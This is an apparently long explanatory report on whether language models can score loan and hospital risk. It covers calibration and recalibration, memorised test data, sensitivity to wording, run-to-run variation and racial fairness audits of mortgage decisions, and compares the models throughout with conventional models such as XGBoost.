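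*TRIAGE* offers one explanation. When a model reasoned about an intensive-care patient, it typically argued for one outcome instead of weighing both. After a one-sided argument, the model assigns nearly all the probability to the answer token. To avoid this, a developer can run the model many times and average the answers, but ten runs cost ten times as much and allow only 11 different scores.

Asking for a written probability may not fix these models' calibration either. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that models trained by reinforcement learning, the usual way to train reasoning models, state their confidence poorly, and usually less accurately than their token probabilities do. Cruz and colleagues found the reverse for most tuned models in 2024. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*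 (2026) warns more generally that one kind of score can be well calibrated while the other is not, so a developer has to test the one the system will use. None of these reasoning tests used credit files or rows of patient data, so the size of the problem there is still unknown.

### Why fine-tuning changes the picture

Fine-tuning on labelled outcomes gives the model direct evidence about the base rate. Gupta and colleagues trained tEHR, their fine-tuned Mistral model, to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one patient is

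loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

If 8 of 100 patients with similar records die, a model that gives each patient a risk of 0.30 has an average log loss of 0.42. The loss is 0.38 for a risk of 0.01 and 0.28, the lowest possible, for a risk of 0.08. Training to minimise this loss on such records therefore pushes the score towards the observed frequency. Logistic regression is trained this way, which is why it tends to be well calibrated without special effort. A language model trained only on general text has not had its scores fitted to the hospital's deaths in this way.

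The table shows the calibration results on the Boston hospital's records. The "same risk for everyone" row is calculated from the outcome rates in the test data. The LLM-initialised transformer is a smaller network that reads medical codes and starts with a language model's embeddings of their descriptions.

| | Death in intensive care | Return to intensive care | Death in hospital | Readmission in 30 days |
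|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome rate | 7.7% | 14.3% | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| **Brier score** | | | | |
| Same risk for everyone | 0.071 | 0.123 | 0.028 | 0.167 |
| tEHR | **0.055** | **0.091** | **0.022** | **0.131** |
| XGBoost | 0.061 | 0.106 | 0.024 | 0.142 |
| Transformer on codes | 0.067 | 0.102 | 0.025 | 0.146 |
| LLM-initialised transformer | 0.060 | 0.096 | 0.023 | 0.137 |
| CLMBR, fine-tuned | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.024 | 0.181 |
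| **Calibration slope** | | | | |
| tEHR | **0.90** | **1.01** | 0.85 | **1.03** |
| XGBoost | 1.12 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Transformer on codes | 0.66 | 1.25 | 1.07 | 0.78 |
| LLM-initialised transformer | 0.70 | 0.70 | **1.01** | 0.84 |
| CLMBR, fine-tuned | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

tEHR had the lowest Brier score on all four tasks. Its error was 20% to 26% below that of the constant prediction, compared with 13% to 15% for XGBoost. Some of this lead comes from better ranking, since tEHR also had the highest AUCs. The slopes are a purer test of calibration, and tEHR's was closest to 1 on three tasks. For death in hospital, its scores were somewhat too extreme, and three of the other models had better slopes.

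Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee calibration. CLMBR was also fine-tuned on these outcomes, but its scores were too extreme on every task. For readmission, its Brier score was worse than that of the constant prediction, even though it ranked patients about as well as the other models. tEHR was tested under favourable conditions, because the outcome rates in its training and test data were nearly identical (7.8% and 7.7% for death in intensive care). Its scores could be miscalibrated at a hospital with a different death rate.

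### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Recalibration leaves the model alone and fits a small correction to its scores, using cases with known outcomes. Platt scaling fits a logistic regression with the model's log-odds, z, as the only feature:

p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

The equation is the same as for the calibration slope, but a and b now adjust the scores. The intercept a moves all the scores up or down, and the slope b spreads them out or pulls them together. As long as b is positive, the ranking and the AUC stay the same.

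Isotonic regression doesn't assume any particular curve. It looks for the best-fitting set of steps that never go down as the score rises:

1. Sort the cases by score and start with their outcomes, 0 or 1.
2. Wherever a lower-scored group has a higher average outcome than the next group up, merge the two and give both their shared average.
3. Repeat until the averages never fall as the score rises.

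For the eight applicants, isotonic regression gives a risk of 0 to G and H; 1/3 to D, E and F; 1/2 to B and C; and 1 to A. One default by a person with a high score isn't enough evidence that A is certain to default. Isotonic regression can correct distortions that Platt scaling can't, but it needs enough cases in each step to give a reliable average. It also gives everyone in a step the same score, which removes any ranking among them.

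With plenty of labels, Platt scaling and isotonic regression can perform equally well. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) compared them on text-rating tasks with 1,000 labels each. For one small reasoning model's written confidence, Platt scaling reduced the ECE from 0.464 to 0.020, and isotonic regression reduced it to 0.019. Temperature scaling, a popular alternative that only divides the log-odds by a constant, reduced it only to 0.398. It can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other, so it corrects poorly for a wrong base rate.

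Conventional models sometimes need recalibration too. In *CredWise* (2026), recalibrating an XGBoost credit model reduced its ECE from 0.286 to 0.059 and its Brier score from 0.216 to 0.127. That Brier score is only slightly better than the 0.133 from giving every borrower the average default rate.

### How many labelled outcomes does this take?

Lee and colleagues report that Platt scaling with only 50 labelled admissions cut MedJev's ECE for death in hospital from 0.286 to about 0.03. This is a modest result, because predicting a risk of zero for everyone would do as well. Fifty admissions contain about one death on average, and more than a quarter of random samples that size would contain none, so Platt scaling could not be fitted to them. With 200 labels, the ECE ranged from 0.014 to 0.064 across the yes-or-no tasks. The best recalibrated scores had an ECE of 0.007 for death and 0.024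 for readmission, slightly better than XGBoost's 0.014 and 0.046.

The number of bad outcomes matters more than the number of rows. If 22.1% of borrowers default, a sample of 200 contains about 44 defaulters, and the 95% margin of error on the default rate is about 6 percentage points. If a lender loses 60% of each $10,000 loan that defaults, the average expected loss per loan could be anywhere from about $980 to $1,670. With a sample of 1,000 loans, the range narrows to about $1,170 to $1,480. The lender also needs separate labelled loans to check the result.

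A lender that knows its overall default rate can make a rough correction without any labelled rows. It adds the same constant to every applicant's log-odds, chosen so that the average score equals the known rate. This should help most when the scores are all too high or all too low, an error that Ren and colleagues often found. It can't fix scores that are too extreme, and the rate has to come from similar applicants, so it is hard to get for a new product.

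Needing a few hundred labels reduces the advantage of zero-shot use but doesn't always remove it, because a conventional model may need more labels to rank people equally well. For emergency admissions, XGBoost caught up with MedJev using about as many labels as recalibration takes, so there is little reason to use the language model. For readmission and loan default, conventional models needed roughly 1,000 labels or more to catch up. A lender or hospital with only a few hundred may do better with a recalibrated language model. (Jev's loan score was the product of two probabilities, so it would need recalibration even if both were accurate.)

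Labels also take time to collect. A hospital knows within 30 days whether a patient has come back, so it could collect several hundred outcomes in a few months. In the Wealthsimple study, it took up to 18 months to observe whether a borrower had defaulted. A new lender might have to set its first prices with uncorrected scores, and when the outcomes arrive, they will cover only the applicants it approved.

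## Do the results hold on new data, under new wording and on a second run?

The accuracy comparisons probably hold on new data. The most likely bias is that a language model's training data included the test data, which would inflate its accuracy, but conventional models were usually more accurate anyway. A language model's individual scores are less dependable. Rewording a prompt, or just sending it again, can change the decision about a borderline applicant, whereas a saved tree ensemble always returns the same score for the same row.

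### Test data that the model has already read

Many of the tables in these tests are public, and copies that include the answers are common on the web pages used to train language models. A model that has memorized a row can give the right answer without predicting anything. Test rows can also end up in the training data of a tree ensemble, but the lender has that data and can check for them. The lender usually can't do this for a language model, because few developers publish their training data.

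Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024), in *Elephants Never Forget*, designed four tests that need only the model's answers:

- **Header:** show the model the first rows of the file and ask for the next ones, word for word.
- **Row completion:** do the same from a random point in the file.
- **Feature completion:** hide one distinctive value in a random row, such as a name or a measurement with many decimals, and ask for it.
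- **First token:** ask only for the first token of the next row, and compare the results with always guessing the most common one.

Nobody could guess such values consistently, so passing the test is strong evidence of memorisation. A model that fails may still have memorised data that the prompt didn't bring out, so failing proves little.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of all six older public tables. On four of them, including the Titanic passenger table and a diabetes table, they also reproduced material from random rows. On Adult, the 1994 census table from the TabLLM tests, they could continue only the opening rows. They showed no sign of having memorised five newer or restricted tables.

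To see whether memory improved predictions, Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 labelled examples and presented each table in four ways. Its accuracy on four of the tables was:

| Table | Original | Irrelevant digits and names altered | Columns and categories reworded | Names and units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic survival (memorised) | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Adult (opening rows memorised) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
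| Income, 2022 census survey | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| FICO credit data (registration required) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

Altering and rewording the rows lowered performance by an average of 6 percentage points on the memorised tables and made no significant difference on the others. The drop was 16 points on Titanic, but only 2 on Adult and 1 on diabetes. The last column shows the effect of removing column names and units, which lowers performance on memorised and new tables alike. GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five memorised tables in their original form, on one of them after rewording, and on none of the five new tables.

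The small loss on Adult suggests that memorised rows explain little of the good results on census income. This study didn't include German Credit, but GPT-4o ranked the German applicants no better than chance in the calibration tests, so any information about them in its training data didn't help.

Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, used a more sensitive test. They hid a fifth of the columns in a row and asked the model to pick the true values from five options. They also asked it to pick the one real row out of five. Five of the six models they list did better than chance on the Taiwanese card data that Datta and Prahallad used, and all six did on Adult. A model that knows which values are common can beat chance without having seen the rows. The researchers treat beating chance as the weakest grade of evidence that a model has seen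 the data, and they didn't measure how much prior exposure raises scores. They also didn't test Claude, the model in the credit study. If Claude had seen the data, its true AUC would be below the reported 0.72, and it would trail the random forest by more.

A worse problem is that a fine-tuned model's training data can contain the test answers. Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, searched the published training data of Tabula-8B, the model reported to beat XGBoost. For a table on whether women were in paid work, they found all 753 test rows with their answers. For another task, naming the weekday of a given date, they found no test rows, but 844 records in unrelated tables paired a test date with its weekday, and removing duplicate rows would not have caught them.

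Tabula-8B did no better than always giving the most common answer on 65 of 165 tables. On a table of bank loans, the model was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 91.9% for the most common answer.

Testing on a lender's own unpublished loans is the best protection against memorisation. Grushina and colleagues used a public table instead, released in 2026 after the models' training. They report that it had no systematic advantage over seven other tables. Memorisation would put the new table at a disadvantage, so the lack of an advantage is little evidence against memorisation.

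### Loans that ended before the model's training

Training data from the test period can also inflate a language model's score, even if it contains none of the test rows. Bordt and colleagues gave GPT-4 20 days of the NASDAQ share index and asked for the next day's value. Its typical error was 0.07% for 2020, before its training data ended, and 1.30% for 2022, afterwards. Repeating the previous day's value would have given an error of 1.20% in 2022. GPT-4 had apparently memorized the 2020 values and could not forecast new ones.

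The LendingClub test by Yang and colleagues, on loans from 2015, has a milder form of this problem. The trees learned only from earlier loans, but Jev, a 2026 model, almost certainly learned from text written after the test loans were repaid or written off. For example, Jev may have learned about the fall in oil prices and so rated an oilfield worker as a higher risk, even though the worker applied before prices fell furthest.

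The effect on ranking is probably much smaller than with share prices, because newspapers don't report whether a particular borrower repaid. General knowledge that a year was bad would raise everyone's score, which changes calibration more than AUC. Still, a fair test needs loans whose outcomes became known after the model's training data ended, and waiting for those outcomes can take 18 months, as in the Wealthsimple study. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment* (Suzuki, 2026) reports that providers retire hosted models on months' notice, so the lender may no longer be able to buy the model it was testing by the time the loans have matured.

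### Changes in wording

Liu, Yang and Adomavicius (2025), in *Robustness is Important*, measured what happens when the data stay the same and only their presentation changes. They simulated rows with ten numerical variables and had GPT-4o-mini predict an eleventh number. The variable names meant nothing, whether "X0" or "First_Variable". The table shows how much each change moved the average error, up or down:

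| Change | 10 examples in prompt | 500 examples in prompt | Fine-tuned on 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables renamed | 26.1% | 29.5% | 2.2% |
| Variables reordered | 3.5% | 11.7% | 0.1% |
| Numbers cut from 15 digits to 10 | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| JSON instead of sentences | 5.7% | 5.8% | 23.8% |
| Examples reordered | 34.0% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

In a second simulation, with differently distributed variables and ten examples, renaming changed the error by 82%. Adding a sentence saying that the order of the examples had no meaning reduced the effect of reordering them from 69% to 44%. With 500 examples, the same sentence increased the effect.

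A random forest doesn't use variable names. Refitting one after reordering the variables or shortening the numbers changed its error by about 0.01%, and reordering the training rows changed it by 0.15%, about as much as a new random seed. TabPFN was in between, at 0.2% to 3.0%. A saved forest needs no refitting, so these changes don't affect it once the lender is using it, as long as the columns are in the order the software expects.

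One likely cause is uneven attention. Liu and colleagues found that a small Llama model gave more weight to the examples at the start and end of the prompt than to those in the middle. It also gave more weight to the variables at the start and end of each example.

These figures come from small, older models and meaningless numbers, so they may exaggerate the problem for credit files. GPT-4's accuracy on the new tables barely changed when Bordt and colleagues reworded the columns. But accuracy can stay the same while individual predictions change, if as many become wrong as become right.

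Format also mattered in tests on loan applications. In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime, Kanubala and colleagues (2025) gave ten open models applications from Ghana, Germany and the United States. When the applications were in JSON, no model beat a simple logistic regression. At least one model beat it by a modest margin on the Ghanaian data when given phrases such as "age is 32", and on the German data when given a plain list or sentence template. Some of these differences may be noise, because the test sets had only about 120 applicants in Ghana and 200 in Germany. Even so, a lender could not have known beforehand which format to choose.

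The order of the answer options can also affect which one a model chooses. In *Maya a1* (2026), rotating the options changed at most 2.4% of the answers from Gemma 4 31B, a recent open model. On one task, it changed 31.7% of the answers from Laya, a model built specifically to choose from a list.

### The same prompt twice

A language model normally picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. In principle, the same prompt should then always give the same answer.

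A model often gives different answers to the same input because computers round decimals, and the order of addition affects the rounding. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the number of requests affects how the server splits up its long sums. The logits therefore differ slightly between runs. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, who consider this changing load the main reason for the variation. If two tokens are nearly tied, the model may choose a different one, which affects everything it writes afterwards. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites a Thinking Machines Lab result in which a model with 235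 billion parameters gave 80 different answers in 1,000 identical runs.

Rounding affects borderline cases most. If it shifts the log-odds of an answer by a small amount d, the answer's probability p changes by about p(1 − p) × d, which is 0.25d at p = 0.5, 0.16d at p = 0.2 and 0.01d at p = 0.01. Measurements in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) fit this pattern, with negligible variation near 0 and 1 and significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. A refusal threshold of 0.25 would be inside that range.

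Suzuki measured how often answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Each service judged from public documents whether a medical device met a requirement, using the labels "satisfied", "not satisfied" and "cannot determine". It received each of 70 prompts five times on one day and five times on the next. The table shows how many prompts had at least one change of answer on the first day.

| Model and service | Label changed | Cited evidence changed |
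|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's Gemini API | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI | 6 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic | 11 | 23 |
| GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI | 14 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, Microsoft | 18 | 25 |

Over both days, 12 of the 14 services changed at least one label. Most of them weren't running at temperature zero, because the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models reject that setting and Google's ignore it. Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at zero, and its labels still changed on Anthropic's own service. Reducing reasoning led to more changed labels in seven of the eight services that allowed it. GPT-6 Luna on OpenAI's service went from 14 changed labels to 42.

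Two runs of GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's service gave different labels 4.6% of the time. At that rate, 460 of 10,000 loan applicants would get a different answer on a second run. However, these prompts contained whole documents, and answers to a yes-or-no question about a short credit file may be more stable.

Overall accuracy can hide changes in individual decisions between runs. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), GPT-5.4 sorted the same 1,131 research records twice. It kept 261 of the 316 relevant records the first time and 262 the second, but it changed its decision on 94 records. A lender that compared only the AUCs of two runs could miss similar changes.

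Changing the prompt's wording adds to this variation. In *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of software security, 5.5% of a model's labels changed between runs at temperature zero and 9.0% changed between versions of the prompt. The broad comparison with conventional models is more stable. When Ding had many students implement the same tests, the language models' error typically varied by about 15% from one student to another, but this seldom changed the conclusion about whether to train a model or prompt one.

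### Twenty applicants in one prompt

Datta and Prahallad put 20 card clients into each prompt, which saves money but creates another source of variation. The model reads all 20 clients' data and its own earlier answers as it scores each client, whereas other people's requests on a busy server affect only the rounding. A mediocre client might look safe after several bad ones. This can't happen with a tree ensemble, which scores each row separately.

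Datta and Prahallad didn't test for such effects and used only one selection of examples for each kind of prompt. The nearest evidence comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which asked five models to rank sets of four applications for jobs, loans or urgent care. The application listed first gained an average of 0.11 places (uncertainty range 0.03 to 0.18), or about one place in every nine lists. The effect on a probability, with 20 people in the prompt instead of four, could be larger or smaller.

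A lender can shuffle the applicants into new groups and compare their scores to check whether a score depends on the other applicants in the group. Scoring applicants one at a time removes this dependence, but the 12 labelled examples must then be sent with each one. Each decision requires 13 rows of input instead of an average of 1.6, so it costs about eight times as much before any discount for repeated text.

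### When the vendor changes the model

A lender that rents a model has to switch when the vendor retires that version, and its old cut-off may not suit the new model. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with a score above 0.20, and the new model's log-odds are 0.3 higher for everyone. Applicants who used to score between 0.16 and 0.20 are now refused, although nothing about them has changed. A real replacement would also rank people differently. The lender has to score past applicants again, refit any recalibration and choose a new cut-off.

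*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that vendors can also change a model without changing its name. In Suzuki's test, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same labels in all five runs on each day, but one or two labels differed between the days, which testing on a single day would have missed. Faults in the serving software can have similar effects. Khatchadourian and Franco describe one in 2025 that made Claude produce random anomalies when the server handled certain numbers of requests together.

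OpenAI offers a "system fingerprint", a code that helps customers notice changes in its system. However, *A review for navigating the trade-offs* reports experiments in which answers differed even when the fingerprint was the same.

A saved tree ensemble stays the same until the lender replaces it, so its scores can become inaccurate as conditions change. If a recession multiplies everyone's odds of default by 1.5, an applicant with a score of 0.20 has a true risk of 0.27, but the ensemble still returns 0.20. This problem, called drift, also affects a fixed language model. With the ensemble, a growing gap between scores and outcomes must come from changes in the applicants, the economy or the incoming data. With a rented model, the lender also has to rule out a change by the vendor.

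### What stable scores cost

Averaging over several wordings makes a score less dependent on any one of them. Four wordings would halve the random error if their errors were independent, but they will help less because they share the same model and data. Five wordings would raise the cost of a GPT-6 Sol decision with an explanation from 0.4 cents to 2 cents, and leave the lender with five explanations for one score. The lender could save money by repeating only the borderline cases. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) cites evidence that a model's uncertainty indicates which answers depend on wording, but not which answers are wrong. It also cites a finding that a fine-tuned model's probabilities don't indicate which predictions would change if developers retrained it with another random seed.

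To get the same output every time, a lender can run an open model on its own machines with software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of load. Suzuki did this with Gemma 4 31B, and all 700 outputs over two days were identical. Without the fixed order, and with eight requests at a time, the output varied on 58 of 70 prompts and the label on 5. Khatchadourian and Franco had attributed such variation to model size, because models with 7 or 8 billion parameters repeated their outputs 100% of the time and one with 120 billion only 12.5% of the time. Suzuki's comparison changed only the serving software, so the software is the better explanation.

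The protection added 18% to the running time and works only if the hardware stays the same. When Suzuki moved the system to a different model of graphics processor, 34 of 776 labels changed. The lender therefore has to keep the hardware and software settings along with the language model, and test again when it replaces a machine.

Saving every input and output is much cheaper, but it only records what the model answered and can't show that the system would give the same answer today. Reading the probabilities of the answer tokens, where the service provides them, also helps, because a small rounding difference then changes the score slightly instead of changing the rest of a written answer.

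A lender can get close to the repeatability of a tree ensemble by running a fixed open model itself, reading the model's token probabilities and scoring one applicant per prompt. But it then gives up the strongest hosted models and much of the convenience that made prompting attractive.

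## Are the decisions fair between groups, and what does discrimination law require?

In two mortgage audits, most of the language models refused more loans when researchers changed only the applicant's race or the racial make-up of the neighbourhood. A conventional model can also approve one group less often, but its only information about race comes from the lender's columns and past cases. US lenders still may not treat applicants differently because of race, but on July 21, 2026, the main federal regulation on credit discrimination stopped covering neutral practices that happen to burden one group more.

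### Three ways to measure fairness

The approval-rate ratio compares how often a lender approves people from two groups:

ratio = P(approved | group A) / P(approved | group B)

If a lender approves 45% of group A and 60% of group B, the ratio of approval rates is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75. Under a rule of thumb from US employment law, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign.

The ratio does not account for who would have repaid. Equal error rates require a model to refuse the same share of good payers in both groups and to approve the same share of future defaulters. Equality of opportunity is looser and requires only the same refusal rate for good payers. Calibration within groups requires the scores to match observed default rates in each group.

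These standards can conflict. Suppose a model gives every applicant a default risk of either 10% or 40%, both figures are accurate in both groups, and the lender approves only the applicants at 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approved (risk of 10%) | 450 | 600 |
| Defaulters among them | 45 | 60 |
| Refused (risk of 40%) | 550 | 400 |
| Would-be defaulters among them | 220 | 160 |
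| Share of good payers refused | 45% | 31% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 17% | 27% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in both groups, but it rejects far more of the good payers in group A because more people in that group have a 40% risk of default. To raise group A's approval rate to 60%, the lender would have to approve 150 of these higher-risk applicants, and about 60 of them would default.

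For a hospital, the most useful measure is often the share of returning patients that the model identifies in each group. If it identifies 60% in one group and 40% in another, patients in the second group get fewer nurse visits for the same need.

An approval ratio can also be above 0.80 when refusal rates are far apart. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites federal figures for ordinary home purchase loans in 2023, when lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants. If all the others count as approved, the ratio is 0.89, even though Black applicants were almost three times as likely to be refused.

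Unequal refusal rates don't prove that race affected the decisions. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that minority applicants tend to have lower credit scores and higher leverage, and that automated systems that aren't given applicants' race also approve them less often. Differences in observable risk explained most of the gap in lenders' refusals. One or two percentage points remained, partly because the data lacked some risk factors. To isolate the effect of race, researchers have to hold everything else constant.

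### GPT-3.5 against conventional models

*Confronting LLMs with Traditional ML* (Liu, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with a random forest and a small neural network on the Adult census table, German Credit and COMPAS. COMPAS is a set of US criminal records for predicting who will reoffend within two years. The task is similar to a lending decision, and a prediction that someone will not reoffend corresponds to an approval.

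| Model on COMPAS | African Americans predicted not to reoffend | Everyone else | Ratio | Accuracy in the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 49.6% | 76.7% | 0.65 | 66%, 67% |
| Neural network | 46.2% | 74.2% | 0.62 | 67%, 66% |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 39.5% | 81.7% | 0.48 | 66%, 66% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples | 36.2% | 61.4% | 0.59 | 63%, 64% |
| GPT-3.5, 50 examples with reversed labels | 49.9% | 47.1% | 1.06 | 48%, 41% |
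| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 46.4% | 65.7% | 0.71 | 61%, 62% |

Without examples, GPT-3.5 was about as accurate as the random forest but much less even-handed. Among people who did not in fact reoffend, it correctly cleared 56% of African Americans and 89% of everyone else. The forest's figures were 66% and 86%. (One of the inputs was the risk rating from the COMPAS software, so part of every model's gap may come from that rating.)

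The census results were worse. Among people who earned more than $50,000, GPT-3.5 correctly identified 84% of the men and 36% of the women. Adding 50 examples to the prompt narrowed that gap from 48 percentage points to 27, and fine-tuning narrowed it to 7, compared with 12 for the neural network.

Liu and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 remained less fair than the conventional models even when given examples. On COMPAS, whether this holds depends on the fairness measure. With examples, GPT-3.5's gap between groups in favourable predictions was 25 points, compared with 27 for the random forest, but among people who did not reoffend, the gap was 21 points, compared with 20.

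They also reversed the labels of the examples, so that "reoffended" became "did not reoffend" and vice versa, to find out whether the unfairness came from the examples or from GPT-3.5's earlier training. Most of the gap disappeared on both COMPAS and the census table, which they take as a sign of bias in the model itself. But reversing the labels also made the predictions much less accurate, and on COMPAS they were worse than coin flips. A model that guesses at random has no gap between groups, wherever its bias came from, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that the bias is in the model.

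Deleting the protected column was a cleaner test of whether GPT-3.5 relied on it directly. Without the race column, the model's gap in favourable predictions on COMPAS fell from 42 points to 24. Without the sex column, its gap on the census table fell from 40 points to 29. GPT-3.5 had therefore used race and sex directly. Its 24-point gap on COMPAS is smaller than the forest's 27, but the forest still had the race column, so a lender that must exclude race can't tell from this which model would be fairer.

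A fairness measure can mislead when a model approves nearly everyone. On the German Credit dataset, GPT-3.5, given no examples, rated 98% of both women and men as good risks. The ratio between the two groups' approval rates was almost exactly 1, but the model was right only about half the time.

### Mortgage audits that change only race

In the best-known lending audit, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, a large commercial model. They made 6,000 versions of 1,000 real mortgage applications by varying the applicant's stated race and credit score, then asked the model whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate.

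Among applicants with average credit scores, GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants. Among those with low scores, the gap was 13.3 percentage points. On average, a Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval as an otherwise identical white applicant, and 22 points higher to get the same interest rate. The model also made less favorable recommendations for Hispanic and older applicants. There was no strong evidence of a difference between men and women or between white and Asian applicants.

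Instructing the model to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap between Black and white applicants at every level of credit score. It also reduced the average gap in interest rates from 0.35 percentage points to 0.14. In practice, though, a lender would leave race out of the prompt.

Bowen and colleagues therefore ran versions in which the application didn't state race but included a name associated with Black or white Americans, or a city with a larger or smaller Black population. The gaps appeared again. They found similar patterns in eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and newer models were not reliably fairer.

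They then tested GPT-4 Turbo on data from real borrowers. When the model wasn't given a borrower's race, its suggested interest rates tracked those of actual lenders and helped predict who would fall behind on payments. Those rates showed no racial gap after accounting for credit risk. When the model was given race, it suggested substantially higher rates for Black borrowers, even though Black and white borrowers fell behind about equally often. Including race made its pricing less fair without any apparent gain in accuracy.

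### A 2026 audit of neighbourhoods

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the neighbourhood alone could change a decision. They took mortgage applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents in five US states, copied each one, and changed the neighbourhood in the copy to a mostly white one with a similar average income in the same metropolitan area. They ran the resulting 8,373 pairs through four small open models with four prompts.

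Three of the models refused the minority-area version of an application significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of the applications, compared with 34.0% of the same applications in white areas, an approval ratio of 0.69. Mistral 7B showed almost no gap.

Instructions against bias had mixed results. The table gives the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points:

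| Model | No instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | near 0 | 1.8 |

A more general instruction to be fair and obey credit law raised Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. Llama Open Finance, which was fine-tuned for financial work, was less biased than the ordinary Llama but still had the second-largest gap.

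It isn't obvious why an instruction worked so well for Bowen and colleagues and so poorly for Agarwal and colleagues. Small models may follow such instructions less reliably than GPT-4 Turbo does. A stated race may also be easier to disregard than a neighbourhood, which can look like a legitimate part of a property's value. Agarwal and colleagues also sent every prompt in a chat format that three of the models had not been tuned on, which they acknowledge could have weakened the instructions.

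The audit probably overstates the gap in a real system. The prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The prompts also stated the minority share of the local population as a percentage, which no careful lender would give to an underwriting model. A postcode is a more realistic clue, and the city tests by Bowen and colleagues are closer to that case.

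Even when a model refused both versions of an application, it often gave different reasons. In New York, Mistral chose an average of 3.5 reasons from a standard list for Hispanic areas and 2.6 for white areas. It included "other" 51% of the time for Hispanic areas and 8% of the time for white areas. An applicant can't do much about "other", and lenders must give refused applicants specific reasons. The instructions against bias made this worse. "Other" was significantly more common for the minority area in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group without the instructions, and in 35 with the general fairness instruction.

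Mistral would therefore have passed an audit that looked only at approvals.

### How race gets in when the column is gone

A lender may delete the race column but leave the applicant's name, postcode and occupation in the file. A scorecard doesn't use the name. It can use the postcode or occupation only if someone builds a feature from it, whose weight then depends on how past borrowers repaid. If people in one postcode defaulted more often, the scorecard will give new applicants from there a worse score, which may affect one ethnic group most. A column that stands in for race in this way is called a proxy. The lender can look for proxies by checking how well each column predicts race, and can read a column's effect from the points in the scorecard.

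A language model learns from its training text to associate names and places with ethnic groups, and those groups with wealth, crime and debt. Every word in the prompt can shift the probability that the model answers "yes", so a name can change a credit score even if nothing in the lender's data shows that the name predicts default. Deleting the race column removes the most direct way for race to affect the score, but names and places can still affect it through these associations.

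Llama Open Finance cited the applicant's credit history as a reason in 52.6% of refusals in Black neighbourhoods in Georgia, compared with 45.9% for the same applicants in white neighbourhoods, even though the prompt contained no credit history.

Fine-tuning on real outcomes should weaken an association that the outcomes contradict, and it did narrow the gaps between groups for GPT-3.5. It may not remove every such association, since Visa's fine-tuned model still seemed to link large amounts to risk.

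An applicant's name doesn't always change a model's decision. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) built 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 12B approved both groups equally often and with equal confidence. But the numbers the model computed internally still encoded race, and the difference between the two groups grew through most of the network.

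The main tests were repeated on two other models, including Llama 3.1 8B, which had the widest gap in the neighbourhood audit. One clue to race may therefore have no effect on a model's decisions while another has a large effect. A lender that tests only names, with a single prompt, could easily miss a problem.

### Reducing the gap

The simplest remedy for either kind of model is to remove information the decision doesn't need. A credit decision never needs the applicant's name. Occupation is harder to judge, because it can predict income but also tends to differ by sex and ethnicity. Jev ranked borrowers almost as well without its separate question about occupation, but the occupation was still in the application it read. A lender would have to delete it there too and measure again how much worse the ranking gets.

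| Tool | Conventional model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a suspected proxy | Refit without the column | Delete it from the prompt, including any free text |
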